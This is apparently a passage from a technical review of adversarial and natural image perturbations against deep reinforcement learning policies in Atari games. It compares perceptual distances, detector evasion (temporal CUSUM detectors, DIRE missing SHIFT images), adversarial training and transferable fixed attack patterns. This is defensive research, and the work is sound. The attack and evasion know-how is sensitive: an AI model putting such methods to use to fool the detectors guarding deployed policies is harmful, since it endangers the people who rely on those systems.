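The table gives the average LPIPS distances that Korkmaz reports for standard-trained policies. Lower values mean the changed frames are closer to the originals.

| Perturbation | BankHeist | James Bond | Pong | River Raid | TimePilot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.066 | 0.262 | 0.613 | 0.271 | 0.134 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.031 | 0.011 | 0.219 | 0.215 | 0.105 |
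| Perspective | 0.040 | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.042 | 0.044 |
| Median blur | 0.167 | 0.071 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.201 |
| Rotation | 0.052 | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.042 | 0.102 |
| Shift | 0.049 | 0.065 | 0.246 | 0.095 | 0.117 |
| Compression | 0.024 | 0.133 | 0.251 | 0.225 | 0.159 |

The natural perturbation is closer to the original than the adversarial one in 27 of the 30 comparisons. The exceptions are blur in BankHeist and TimePilot, and compression in TimePilot. Perspective changes are the closest to the original overall. In Pong, their distance is 0.014, compared with 0.613 for the adversarial perturbation, and the policy loses nearly every point under either one.

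This result is stronger than the one for lost reward. If the errors Korkmaz lists are standard errors, 21 of the 30 differences exceed two standard errors, and the ordinary change is closer in 20 of those. The exception is blur in BankHeist, where the attack is closer. Five of the nine smaller differences are in TimePilot, where only perspective differs clearly from the attack.

One of the rotation entries looks like a copying mistake, because Pong and TimePilot have exactly the same distance and error, 0.1020 ± 0.0115, although the games look different and the angles were 3° and 5°. Almost no correction would change the Pong ranking, but one might change the TimePilot ranking.

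### The adversarial budget changes the ranking

All 30 comparisons use the same attack at a single, unstated budget. Sun and colleagues measured several attacks at two budgets in Freeway, against the diffusion-defended agent DP-DQN, and measured four of Korkmaz's changes. They also report SSIM (structural similarity), an older measure that compares brightness, contrast and local structure. An SSIM of 1 means two images are identical.

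| Perturbation in Freeway | LPIPS (lower is closer) | SSIM (higher is closer) |
|---|---:|---:|
| PGD, 1/255 | 0.0018 | 0.997 |
| PA-AD, 1/255 | 0.0027 | 0.996 |
| Rotation by 1° | 0.035 | 0.824 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.046 | 0.943 |
| Shift by one pixel | 0.074 | 0.605 |
| PGD, 15/255 | 0.167 | 0.746 |
| PA-AD, 15/255 | 0.237 | 0.589 |
| Blur | 0.354 | 0.597 |

At a budget of 1/255, the attacks produce images far closer to the original than any of the ordinary changes do. Even the one-degree rotation has a distance about 19 times that of PGD. At 15/255, the attacked images are farther from the original than those from every ordinary change except blur. If PGD's distance follows a power law between these two budgets, it passes the rotation's at about 6/255 and the shift's at about 9/255. Two points are too few to locate these crossings precisely, but both must lie between 1/255 and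 15/255.

Korkmaz reports an LPIPS distance of 0.613 for Carlini–Wagner in Pong, more than twice that of any 15/255 attack in Sun and colleagues' Freeway tests. The games differ, and the LPIPS versions may too, but 0.613 is surprisingly high for a method that searches for the smallest damaging change. Her attack was probably far more visible than it needed to be. Li and colleagues found that PGD at 1/255 is enough to make a standard DQN lose every point in Pong, and a change of one grey level is about the faintest an ordinary screen can show.

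A fair ranking therefore has to compare perturbations that do similar harm. Against an undefended policy, a small adversarial budget causes a collapse, so the adversarial perturbation can be both more damaging and harder to see. This changes when the policy has a defence that makes small budgets useless. In Freeway, DP-DQN scored about 30 points, its normal score, under the 1/255 attacks and 29.0 under PGD at 15/255. It scored 27.2 under the one-degree rotation and 26.8 under the one-pixel shift, both of which are closer to the original by LPIPS than the 15/255 attacks. Korkmaz's pattern appears there, though the gap in score is only about two points.

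The ranking also depends on the metric. The one-pixel shift is closer to the original than PGD at 15/255 by LPIPS, but further away by SSIM. Zhang, Isola and colleagues note that SSIM wasn't designed for images whose geometry changes, so LPIPS is probably the better guide here. A person would likely agree with LPIPS, since the shifted screen is still cleanly drawn, while noise of fifteen grey levels covers the screen in visible grain.

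### Whether "imperceptible" fits

A good ranking doesn't make a change invisible, as Korkmaz's brightness setting for TimePilot shows. It multiplies every pixel by 2.4 and subtracts 260. If the program then clips the results to the range from 0 to 255, some typical values change as follows:

| Original brightness | 50 | 100 | 120 | 150 | 200 | 220 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| New brightness | 0 | 0 | 28 | 100 | 220 | 255 |

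Every pixel at 108 or below turns black, and every pixel at 215 or above turns white. The 106 levels in between stretch to fill almost the whole range. The visible effect depends on which levels the game uses, but darkening a mid-grey area from 120 to 28 is noticeable. The LPIPS distance from the original is nevertheless slightly smaller for this setting (0.105) than for the Carlini–Wagner attack (0.134).

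Korkmaz doesn't say whether she clipped the values. Without clipping, the network would receive numbers from −260 to 352, a range no screen can display, so it would be unclear what a person was supposed to see.

Sun and colleagues object to the geometric changes as well. They accept that small ones are hard to see, but say that people can easily detect the 3° rotation and the larger shift in Pong. They illustrate this judgement with example frames but didn't test it on viewers. A 3° rotation makes a horizontal line across an 84-pixel frame about 4.4 pixels (84 × tan 3°) higher at one end than at the other, so Pong's horizontal walls visibly slope.

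The word "imperceptible" suits some of Korkmaz's milder settings better, and might be accurate for someone who can't compare the original and perturbed frames side by side. The 1.4° rotation in BankHeist tilts the same line by about two pixels, and the shift in James Bond moves the picture by one pixel.

### Judging a frame without the original

Computing LPIPS or SSIM requires the original frame. A researcher has it, but the policy and an operator watching a camera feed don't, so they can only compare the changed frame with what such frames normally look like.

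Sun and colleagues estimate how noticeable a perturbation is from the reconstruction error of the autoencoder they trained for SHIFT. In Freeway, the average error was about 3.5 for attacks with a budget of 1/255 and between 4.4 and 6.1 for those with a budget of 15/255. For the ordinary changes, it was 5.8 for blur, 6.4 for rotation, 9.3 for the shift and 15.3 for brightness and contrast. By this measure, most of the ordinary changes are easier to notice than even the large-budget attacks, which is the reverse of what LPIPS suggests.

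The autoencoder has learned where the lanes lie and how bright they are, so a shifted or brightened frame differs from the learned pattern almost everywhere. Someone new to Freeway hasn't learned these details, so the shifted frame would look normal to them, while the grain from a 15/255 attack would look like a fault. An experienced player, or an operator who sees the same camera view every day, might be more sensitive to shifts and brightness changes, as the autoencoder is.

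On the same test, SHIFT's images have errors of only 1.0 to 1.1, lower than those for one-level noise. But the attack reduces this error while it builds each image, so the result isn't independent evidence of realism. Sun and colleagues also tried DIRE, a method that recognises diffusion-generated images by how accurately a diffusion model can reconstruct them. It flagged more than 95% of ordinary diffusion-generated frames but less than 5% of SHIFT's. They trained DIRE's classifier only on clean frames and ordinary generated ones, and training it on SHIFT's images too might improve its detection rate.

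An operator may also notice a change without suspecting an attack. They may blame a blurred or tilted picture on a dirty lens or a loose mount, and carry on. Fine-grained noise that changes from frame to frame has fewer innocent explanations, although a bad connection could cause it.

### Watching the frames in sequence

Someone who watches the game in motion can also check whether each frame follows from the last. In Freeway, Sun and colleagues tested two detectors that do this automatically. Both calculate the Wasserstein distance between neighbouring frames and compare it with the distances in undisturbed play.

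One detector raises an alarm when three steps in a row exceed the normal median by more than five times the median absolute deviation, a measure of ordinary variation. The other, CUSUM, adds up smaller deviations in a running total that cannot fall below zero. Each step adds the deviation minus an allowance of 1.5, and the detector raises an alarm when the total passes 3. Deviations of 2.5 would each add 1 and trigger the alarm at the fourth step, while deviations of 1 would never trigger it.

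Both detectors caught every attack at 15/255 and MinBest at 1/255. Both missed PGD and PA-AD at 1/255, the one-degree rotation, the one-pixel shift and both versions of SHIFT.

The detectors missed the rotation and the shift because applying the same tilt or shift to every frame leaves the distances between consecutive frames almost normal. A large-budget attack computes a new noise pattern for each frame, so consecutive frames differ more than the game's movement would explain. A camera knocked out of place mid-run would cause one jump, but the detector that requires three unusual steps in a row could miss that too.

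These results apply to two detectors with hand-set thresholds. Sun and colleagues report only whether each attack was caught, without false-alarm rates, and didn't run the detectors on blur, brightness changes or the 3° rotation. A simple program that checked the position of Freeway's lane markings would catch the shift. They also found that MinBest is detectable at 1/255, which shows that a perturbation with a low LPIPS distance can still disturb the sequence.

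Franzmeyer and colleagues set a false-alarm rate of 3% in their simulated control tasks. Their detector learned how the undisturbed system moves and used CUSUM to decide when to raise an alarm. It caught older attacks almost every time, but rarely caught their illusory attacks, which keep the false observations consistent with normal movement. A constant tilt has the same kind of consistency, which makes it harder to notice, and it requires no calculation.

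### Asking people

Neither Korkmaz nor Sun and colleagues tested human viewers, although both make claims about what people can see. In a related study, Franzmeyer and colleagues showed ten people a normal video of two simple systems, a pole balancing on a cart and a swinging pendulum. The participants then watched a mix of normal and attacked videos, and said whether each showed the same system as the first video. They recognised the older attacks with high accuracy, but flagged illusory attacks about as often as normal videos.

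With only ten participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference between the illusory and the normal videos. It also has limited relevance to the dispute over images, because it included no blur, tilt or pixel noise. The attacks changed numbers such as the pole's angle, which the videos then displayed, so the participants were judging implausible movement.

A study that addressed the dispute would show people game or driving footage with equally harmful perturbations. For each policy, researchers would find the weakest setting of each perturbation that removes, say, half of the achievable score, and use only those settings. This would avoid comparing an unnecessarily strong attack with a mild rotation, or the reverse. The study would need both undefended and defended policies, because an attack on a defended policy requires a larger perturbation.

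One group of viewers would compare the changed frame with the original, a second would see single frames, and a third would watch video. Some viewers should know the game well and others not at all. The study would also need unaltered footage, because people report differences that aren't there. In the same-or-different test by Zhang, Isola and colleagues, viewers saw 40 control pairs, of which 32 were identical and 8 had heavy noise. They called 70.4% of these pairs the same, so even if they spotted every noisy pair, they wrongly saw a difference in about 12% of the identical ones.

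A single score could then combine harm and visibility. Franzmeyer and colleagues do this by giving an attack no credit for episodes in which the detector catches it. A perturbation with an impact of 0.9 that viewers catch 80% of the time would score 0.18, while one with an impact of 0.5 that they catch 10% of the time would score 0.45. Viewers should also say what they think caused the change, since a tilt that everyone sees but nobody reports may do as much damage as an unseen one.

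## Whether adversarial training weakens policies against natural changes

A dirty lens or a loose camera mount changes many pixels by far more than the one grey level that defended Atari policies are usually trained to withstand, so a norm-bounded defence might not help against such faults. Korkmaz makes the stronger claim that adversarially trained policies cope with them less well than policies with no defence. If so, adversarial training protects against a skilled attacker but makes policies less reliable under ordinary faults, which are probably much more common.

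The tests covered two defended agents, RADIAL and SA-DDQN (SA-DQN with double Q-learning). Both were trained to keep their preferred action under any change to the input within a norm budget.

### Defended policies at fixed settings

The table gives impacts, from 0 (no loss) to 1, in BankHeist and Pong. Korkmaz used the same settings here as in her comparison with the Carlini–Wagner attack. (A few of the standard-trained figures differ from the ones she gives there, by at most 0.005.)

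| Change | BankHeist: SA-DDQN | RADIAL | Standard | Pong: SA-DDQN | RADIAL | Standard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Compression | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.962 |
| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Median blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.000 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
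| Shift | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Of the 36 impacts, 32 are at least 0.95. The defences clearly fail against most of these changes, but standard training does too, so the table gives little evidence of which is more fragile. The impact on SA-DDQN is lower than on the standard agent in five of the twelve comparisons, higher in four and the same in three. The impact on RADIAL is lower in three and higher, by at most 0.04, in seven.

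The only very large gap between a defended agent and the standard one is under blur in BankHeist, where SA-DDQN keeps almost its whole score while the standard agent loses nearly everything. RADIAL also collapses there, so norm-bounded training doesn't always make an agent resistant to blur.

The choice of settings may have biased the comparison in favor of defended policies. If Korkmaz picked settings because they broke standard-trained policies, that alone would make the figures in the standard columns high. A defended policy that failed just as badly at those settings, which were not chosen to break it, would then compare better with the standard policies than it should.

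### The severity sweep

Korkmaz's stronger evidence comes from varying the strength of a change. Brightening the image by an offset between 3.1 and 20 had an impact close to 1 on the adversarially trained policy and almost none on the standard-trained policy. The fixed tests in BankHeist and Pong used an offset of 40 and also raised the contrast, which may be enough to break both kinds of policy and hide a gap that appears at milder settings. She reports that the standard policy also held up better over a wide range of rotations, contrasts and compression levels.

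Korkmaz doesn't name the game or the defended agent in the figure's caption or in her discussion of it. The agent is probably SA-DDQN, because her 2021 version of the sweep covers the same four changes and compares SA-DDQN with ordinary double Q-learning, averaged over ten games. She doesn't name the Atari game there either.

The attack scores that Li and colleagues measured provide a rough check. A PGD attacker with a budget of 3/255 can brighten every pixel by three grey levels. Under that attack, their SA-DQN lost nothing in Pong or Freeway and about 2% of its score in BankHeist, but it lost 55% in RoadRunner. A collapse at an offset of 3.1 would therefore be more plausible in RoadRunner than in the other three games, where it would be surprising. In those games, it would mean that either PGD failed to find one of the simplest changes available to it or Korkmaz's agent was less robust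 than theirs. Without the game's name, it is unclear whether the sweep contradicts the earlier results or comes from a game where SA-DQN was already weak.

### Scores from a second laboratory

Sun and colleagues tested SA-DQN alongside an undefended DQN, using four of the same kinds of change. The table gives average scores.

| Change | Pong: DQN | Pong: SA-DQN | Freeway: DQN | Freeway: SA-DQN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
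| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 23 | 25 |
| Blur | −21 | −20 | 18 | 27 |
| Rotation by 1° | −20 | −18 | 26.6 | 21 |
| Shift by one pixel | −21 | −21 | 26 | 24 |

SA-DQN scores higher than the DQN in five of the eight cases, lower in two, and the same in one. Under brightness and contrast changes in Pong, SA-DQN still beats its opponent by 11 points while the DQN loses every point, the reverse of the result in Korkmaz's sweep.

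SA-DQN scores lower than DQN under rotation and shift in Freeway, but it probably also scores lower without any disturbance. Li and colleagues' undisturbed SA-DQN scored 30.0, compared with 33.9 for their standard DQN. If Sun and colleagues' SA-DQN also started at about 30, it lost 30% of its score under rotation and 20% under the shift. Their DQN, which started at 34.1, lost 22% under rotation and 24% under the shift. Measured by impact, SA-DQN would then be more fragile only under rotation.

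All eight SA-DQN scores also have a reported error of zero, so a gap of two or three points could easily come from the particular networks tested. Sun and colleagues write that Korkmaz's changes reveal the brittleness of methods such as SA-DQN. That is true in Pong, where SA-DQN loses nearly every point under three of the four changes. But the undefended DQN does no better under those three, so the losses don't show that the defence caused the brittleness.

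### What could explain the conflict

The two studies may have used different settings. Sun and colleagues list the rotation angle and the size of the shift with their scores, but not the strength of the blur or of the brightness and contrast change. Different settings alone can't easily explain the Pong scores, though. If the brightness change was as strong as Korkmaz's, SA-DQN should have played badly, as SA-DDQN did in her table, but SA-DQN scored 11. If the change was much milder, the DQN should still have played well, at least if her sweep applies to Pong, but the DQN lost every point.

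Frame stacking is another possible explanation. Sun and colleagues give the policy one frame at a time instead of the usual stack of four, while Korkmaz doesn't mention stacking when she describes her training set-up. A policy that sees several frames can detect motion by subtracting one from the next, which cancels a uniform change in brightness. For example, if a pixel goes from 50 to 200 as the ball arrives, the difference is 150. If both frames are 20 levels brighter, the pixel goes from 70 to 220, and the difference is still 150.

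A single-frame policy can't compare pixels across frames, although it can compare neighbouring pixels within one frame. Frame stacking might therefore explain why Korkmaz's standard agent withstood brightening and Sun and colleagues' DQN did not, but it wouldn't explain why SA-DQN did so much better than the DQN, since both saw single frames.

Frame preprocessing could also matter for shifts and rotations. Sun and colleagues, following Zhang and colleagues, crop the screen by an amount that differs between games. Shifting the image before cropping it may bring real parts of the game in at the edge, whereas a program that shifts it afterwards has to fill the edge with something, such as a black strip that the policy never saw in training.

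The agents also differ. Korkmaz trained hers with double Q-learning and prioritised experience replay, which repeats surprising past experiences more often. The undisturbed BankHeist scores showed that agents of the same name can differ greatly between laboratories. Even two networks trained with the same code can differ if they start from different random weights. Korkmaz's errors measure variation over ten runs of the game, so they are little guide to how a second SA-DDQN, trained from scratch, would have performed.

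### The frequency explanation

Korkmaz explains the fragility of defended policies by spatial frequency. Her measure E(f), the energy of an image at frequency f, comes from its Fourier transform:

F(u, v) = 1/(I · J) · Σₓ Σ_y s(x, y) · e^(−2πi(ux/I + vy/J))

Here s(x, y) is the brightness at position (x, y), I and J are the image's width and height, and i is the square root of −1.

In a row of four pixels, raising each pixel by one grey level gives the pattern 1, 1, 1, 1, which has all its energy at frequency 0. Alternately raising and lowering them by one level gives 1, −1, 1, −1, which has all its energy at frequency 2, the highest that four pixels can represent. The two patterns are equally large in the ℓ∞ norm, but the first looks like a slight brightening and the second like fine grain.

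Korkmaz classifies her natural changes by frequency. Changes in brightness, contrast and perspective are mainly low-frequency, although perspective also affects high frequencies. Compression, blur, rotation and shift are high-frequency. She argues that training against high-frequency perturbations makes a policy more vulnerable to perturbations in other parts of the spectrum.

The division into bands is only approximate. A brightness offset changes only F(0, 0), the average brightness of the image, but a contrast factor α multiplies every wave by α, so it changes the energy at every frequency. Low-frequency energy fell in River Raid probably because Korkmaz's setting there darkens the screen heavily, whereas her BankHeist setting brightens it and would raise the energy at frequency 0. As the ball example showed, a shift barely changes E(f).

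The basic idea is still plausible, and the linear Pong policy shows how it could work. In that example, "up" scored 0.02 higher than "down", and the absolute values of the pixel weights added up to 10. If half of that total comes from positive weights and half from negative ones, brightening the whole screen evenly has no effect because the weights cancel. An attack that raises some pixels by one level and lowers others by one level still reverses the choice.

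Now suppose adversarial training reduces the total to 4, but leaves only weights that favour "down" when the screen gets brighter. The attacker can move the gap by only 0.016, so the policy keeps its action. But brightening the screen by 3.1 levels moves the gap by 0.049, and the policy chooses "down". The undefended policy withstands this brightening but fails under the attack. Korkmaz's sweep has the same pattern.

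The most damaging pattern has also changed, from a mix of raised and lowered pixels to an even brightening, which has a lower frequency. However, the SA-DQN penalty does not force the remaining weights to have the same sign. If they also cancelled out, the defended policy would withstand both the attack and the brightening.

In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, Korkmaz (2021) compared the frequencies of adversarial perturbations for a standard agent and an adversarially trained one, SA-DDQN, in RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway. She computed Carlini–Wagner perturbations smaller than 1/255 and averaged their energy at each frequency. The perturbations for SA-DDQN had a larger share of their energy at low frequencies. She concluded only that adversarially trained policies "may be more sensitive" to low-frequency perturbations.

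The caution is justified because the averages cover only frames on which an attack within the budget succeeded. Li and colleagues could certify at least 99% of SA-DQN's actions in BankHeist and Freeway, and no attack within the budget can succeed on a certified frame. For an agent like theirs, the averages would describe only a few unusual frames. Korkmaz's agents may have had fewer certifiable actions, which would be another difference between the laboratories.

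Knowing the direction in which a policy is most sensitive also doesn't tell us how sensitive it is in that direction. Suppose a standard policy has a sensitivity of 10 to high frequencies and 3 to low ones, and adversarial training reduces these to 1 and 2. The trained policy is now most sensitive to low frequencies, but it is less sensitive to them than the standard policy. Testing whether training increased sensitivity to low frequencies requires applying perturbations of the same size and frequency to both policies.

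Before the work on Atari policies, research on image classifiers had suggested that adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Korkmaz also recounts an earlier concern that such training may make models less robust to changes that are not norm-bounded.

If the frequency explanation is right, a defended policy should cope better than a standard one when fine detail disappears and worse when overall brightness changes. The blur results fit, because SA-DQN or SA-DDQN did better than the standard agent in all four blur tests, two in each laboratory, though in one by only a single point. The brightness results mostly don't fit, because outside Korkmaz's sweep the defended agent did better in three tests out of four. The compression result is also hard to reconcile with the explanation, because compression removes fine detail, yet the defended agent was more fragile under it in the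 sweep.

### Where the sensitive pixels are

Two further sets of experiments ask which parts of the screen a policy is sensitive to. Korkmaz's 2021 method, KMAP, blackens one pixel at a time and calculates

K(x, y) = Q(s, a\*) − Q(s, a′)

where a\* is the action the policy prefers on the original image and a′ is the action it prefers with pixel (x, y) black. She then divides the ℓ1 norm of the whole map by its ℓ2 norm. If n pixels matter equally and the rest don't matter at all, this ratio is √n, so squaring it gives a rough count of the sensitive pixels. An 84 by 84 image has 7,056.

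| Game | Ratio, standard | Ratio, SA-DDQN | Pixels, standard | Pixels, SA-DDQN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Freeway | 53.7 | 20.5 | 2,887 | 419 |
| BankHeist | 38.4 | 4.9 | 1,475 | 24 |
| RoadRunner | 33.1 | 11.3 | 1,099 | 128 |
| Pong | 49.8 | 2.0 | 2,480 | 4 |

The defended agent's sensitivity is concentrated on far fewer pixels than the standard agent's, and often on different ones. In Freeway, the standard agent is sensitive where the player moves, while SA-DDQN's sensitive pixels form a grid. Korkmaz suggests that adversarial training separates a policy's weaknesses from the features that matter for playing well. Standard training doesn't reliably connect them either. In RoadRunner, the standard agent is sensitive to a part of the screen that the player can't reach.

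A policy that depends on a few pixels might fail when a shift moves an edge across them, which could help explain SA-DQN's trouble with geometric changes in Freeway. But having few sensitive pixels may just mean that the defence works, because K is zero wherever blackening a pixel leaves the action unchanged, and SA-DDQN is trained to keep the action unchanged. Korkmaz also measured how blackening a pixel changes the action probabilities, and by that measure the sensitivity of both agents is spread almost evenly over the screen.

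*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) uses gradients instead of single pixels. For each frame, Korkmaz calculates the direction of change that most quickly weakens the policy's preference for its chosen action. She then finds the single direction that best summarises all the frames in a set of games and displays it as a map. SA-DDQN's map is again concentrated in small areas, mostly away from the standard agent's. In RoadRunner and Freeway, the size of SA-DDQN's gradient also varies more from frame to frame, so the policy may be stable on most frames and very sensitive on a few.

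Korkmaz reports that, in the Fourier transforms of these maps, the defended agents' strongest waves are more evenly spread and have a different orientation. These results don't clearly repeat the earlier finding about low frequencies.

She also measured how natural changes alter the maps. Let L be a matrix that combines the gradients from undisturbed play, G the main sensitive direction in those games, and G′ the main direction in games with a changed image. The feature correlation quotient is

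Λ = (G′ᵀ L G′) / (Gᵀ L G)

Λ runs from 0 to 1. If undisturbed play has a sensitivity of 4 along one direction and 1 along another, then Λ = 1/4 when the direction found from the changed games is the second, and Λ = 1 when it is the first.

In Freeway, Λ was 0.99 between two sets of undisturbed games, 0.87 under the brightness and contrast change, and 0.14 under rotation. In Pong, it was only 0.49 between undisturbed sets, which means much of the variation there is unrelated to image changes, but blur still reduced it to 0.08. A policy's weak points therefore depend on what kind of images it receives. This suggests a limit on SA-DDQN, whose penalty reduces sensitivity only around training frames. A rotated screen may expose different weaknesses that the penalty did not reduce.

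That would make the training useless against rotation, but not harmful. Korkmaz doesn't split the Λ figures by training method, so we can't tell from them whether the maps of defended policies change more than those of standard ones.

### "Can weaken" or "does weaken"

Fewer experiments than papers support the claim that adversarial training weakens policies against natural changes. Korkmaz's 2024 workshop paper, *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that adversarially trained policies are neither robust nor safe. But it explicitly restates results from her earlier work, including the severity sweep, so it is not a replication.

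It also repeats figures from her *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021), in which a perturbation computed from a standard-trained policy for the game CrazyClimber reduced the performance of adversarially trained policies by 54.6% in RoadRunner and 65.9% in Pong. These perturbations are adversarial, not natural, and the workshop paper gives no matching figures for standard-trained targets. The results are therefore evidence that adversarially trained policies still have weaknesses, but not that adversarial training added any.

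Korkmaz states the claim about natural changes more strongly in her abstract than in her discussion of the sweep. In the discussion, she writes that robustness to norm-bounded perturbations "can come at the cost of a loss in robustness" to natural ones. In the abstract, she writes without qualification that standard training produces more robust policies than adversarial training does.

There is some evidence that adversarial training can weaken a policy against natural changes. The sweep reports one clear case, the linear example shows how such a case could arise, and Sun and colleagues found a smaller one under rotation in Freeway. This support is thin because the sweep's game is unknown. The evidence does not show that adversarial training generally has this effect. SA-DQN outscored the undefended DQN in most of Sun and colleagues' tests, and in Korkmaz's table SA-DDQN and the standard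 agent perform about equally well, except under blur, where SA-DDQN does better.

Measuring how often adversarial training does harm would require testing many games, training runs and defences. The four games that Li and colleagues used are a good start because other laboratories have already published scores for defended agents on them. Adding environments designed to test generalisation would provide the first test of Korkmaz's 2021 prediction about them. Each method would need about ten separately trained networks per game, with the same code, cropping and frame stacking throughout.

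Besides SA-DQN and RADIAL, the sweep should cover WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN, which Korkmaz did not test. Sun and colleagues also list a defence built on SortNet, a network architecture designed for certified robustness. Testing it could show whether any harm comes from the training penalty or from low sensitivity itself. Two other recent defences, GRAD and PROTECTED, are less practical because they take more than 20 hours to train on fairly simple tasks without images, and Sun and colleagues consider them too computationally demanding for image inputs.

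For each network, researchers would increase each change in small steps and record the setting at which the policy has lost half its own achievable score. Suppose a standard policy reaches that point at a brightness offset of 25 and a defended one at 4. A single test at 40 would hide this difference, because both policies would show an impact near 1. The steps should include darkening as well as brightening, since a policy may tolerate one and not the other.

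Two controls would help identify the cause. The first would give a standard agent the same extra training as Li and colleagues' defended agents, but without the defence. The second would vary the perturbation budget used in training, for example from 1/255 to 3/255 and 5/255. If adversarial training itself reduces tolerance, the thresholds should fall as the budget grows, for most defences in most games. If they fall only for SA-DQN, its particular penalty is the more likely cause. If the undefended control loses as much tolerance as the defended agents, the cause is the extra training.

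## What the comparison means for securing a policy

A perturbation that removes all of a policy's reward is a minor risk if an attacker must control the robot's software to apply it, but a serious one if a loose screw is enough. Which perturbations to guard against therefore depends on how much reward each one removes, what an attacker must know and have access to, and how often the same change happens by accident.

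### What each attacker needs

| Perturbation | Knowledge of the policy | True image at every step | Computing time per image | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image change | None | No | Practically none | Lens, mount or video stream |
| Fixed pattern computed on another policy | None | No | Practically none | Video stream |
| PGD, MinBest or PA-AD | Network weights | Yes | About 0.02 s | Video stream |
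| SHIFT | Weights, value function and defences | Yes | About 0.2 s | Video stream |

Sun and colleagues measured the times in the last two rows on a workstation with a fast graphics card. If a camera delivers 30 images a second, an attacker has 0.033 seconds to alter each one. PGD is fast enough, but the camera delivers six images in the time SHIFT takes to alter one. With an older diffusion design, SHIFT needed about five seconds per image. Unlike real traffic, an Atari emulator can pause until the attacker has finished.

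Most of these attacks require someone to alter the video between the camera and the policy. *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kang et al., 2024) lists such man-in-the-middle attacks among the realistic cases. If the camera signs each image cryptographically and the robot's computer rejects any image with a wrong signature, an attacker on the connection can't use any of these attacks, whatever their size or method. Signing doesn't protect against a tilted camera, because the camera still signs the tilted images correctly.

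An attacker can alter a camera's image without touching the software. People commonly cover or spray-paint surveillance cameras, and security researchers have dazzled cameras with lasers, stuck patterned film on lenses and put printed patterns on road signs. Most of that research targeted image classifiers and object detectors, and it doesn't show how much reward a reinforcement learning policy would lose.

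An attacker can also change the scene. *REDACT* (Kirdwichai, Driskell-Poole and colleagues, 2026) tested policies for a four-legged robot with a depth camera, which records the distance at each pixel. Two existing policies cleared plain hurdles in nine out of ten trials on the real robot. With cardboard pillars beside the hurdles, they failed all ten, often by steering off the route into a pillar. The pillars didn't block the way or change the best route. Strictly, this is a change to the environment, not an observation perturbation, but anyone could make it without knowing anything about the robot.

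### Adversarial patterns that need no access to the target

It would be easy to conclude that only ordinary image changes work without access to the policy. Huang and colleagues had already found that adversarial perturbations carry over from one policy to another, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* describes a case in which the attacker needs even less. Korkmaz took a single frame from a standard-trained policy's game and computed the direction v that most easily changed the policy's action there. She then added the same pattern to every frame that a different policy received:

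s\* = s + κ · v / ‖v‖₂

Here, s is the target's frame and κ sets the pattern's ℓ2 size. The attacker computes v once, before the game starts, and never needs the target's weights or frames. For comparison, Korkmaz also added Gaussian noise of the same ℓ2 size.

The targets in the next table were adversarially trained SA-DDQN policies. The figures are impacts, from 0 to 1.

| Target's game | Gaussian noise | Pattern from the same game | Pattern from another game |
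|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pong | 0.019 | 1.000 | 0.659 |
| BankHeist | 0.061 | 0.758 | 0.241 |
| RoadRunner | 0.023 | 0.397 | 0.546 |

Adversarial patterns can do great damage without access to the target policy, even when the policy has a defence against adversarial perturbations. Noise of the same size did almost nothing, so the damage came from the direction of the pattern.

The result doesn't contradict the certificates, though. When Li and colleagues tested SA-DQN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, they could certify every action in Pong against changes of up to one grey level per pixel. If Korkmaz's agent was similar, a pattern that made it lose every point must have changed some pixels by more than that. An ℓ2 limit allows this because the change can be concentrated in a few pixels. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one grey level has an ℓ2 size of about 84/255, or 0.33, on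 an 84 by 84 frame. A pattern of the same size on only ten pixels can change each by 0.33/√10, or about 27 grey levels.

How well a pattern transfers also depends on how the attacker computes it. Korkmaz used both Carlini–Wagner and a variant called ENR, which produces patterns that change fewer pixels. Against standard-trained policies in BankHeist, a fixed ENR pattern from the same game had an impact of 0.764, while a Carlini–Wagner pattern had an impact of 0.118. She doesn't say which method produced the patterns for SA-DDQN.

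In James Bond, an ENR perturbation computed afresh for each frame had an impact of 0.098, while one fixed pattern reached 0.612. The fresh perturbations pushed the agent towards a different action each time, whereas the fixed pattern kept pushing it towards the same one, which stopped it from jumping far enough over obstacles. A fixed pattern from another game had an impact of 0.910. Korkmaz's brightness change had almost exactly the same impact in her later comparison, in which all six ordinary changes beat Carlini–Wagner in James Bond. The two experiments may not have used the same agents, but the match makes it more likely that Carlini–Wagner was a weak attack for that game.

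These fixed patterns still have to line up with the network's input pixel by pixel. A sticker on the lens would be out of focus and blur into a broad smudge, so the patterns are mainly a threat when an attacker can alter the video stream.

Attackers may also find it easier to get the weights than the table suggests, because developers build on shared components. Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, studied world models, which predict how a scene will change after each action. A robot's developers may use one world model to plan its actions, train its policy and evaluate its behaviour. The model's encoder, E, first compresses an image into a short list of numbers. An attacker who has the weights can look for an altered image that solves

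minimise D( E(x_target), E(x_altered) ) subject to ‖x_altered − x_real‖∞ ≤ ε

where D is a distance between the compressed images. The altered image looks like the real one, but the model continues from a different situation, such as one with the robot's arm in another position. Pixel noise within a norm budget can thus have much the same effect inside the model as SHIFT's false images. Rathbun and colleagues report that adversarial training of the encoder makes the models significantly more robust.

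### When nobody is attacking

An attacker can pick the most harmful change available, but faults happen at their own rates. If fault i occurs on a share pᵢ of trips and costs Lᵢ when it does, the two risks are

expected loss from faults = Σ pᵢ · Lᵢ

loss from an attacker = the largest Lᵢ among the changes the attacker can make

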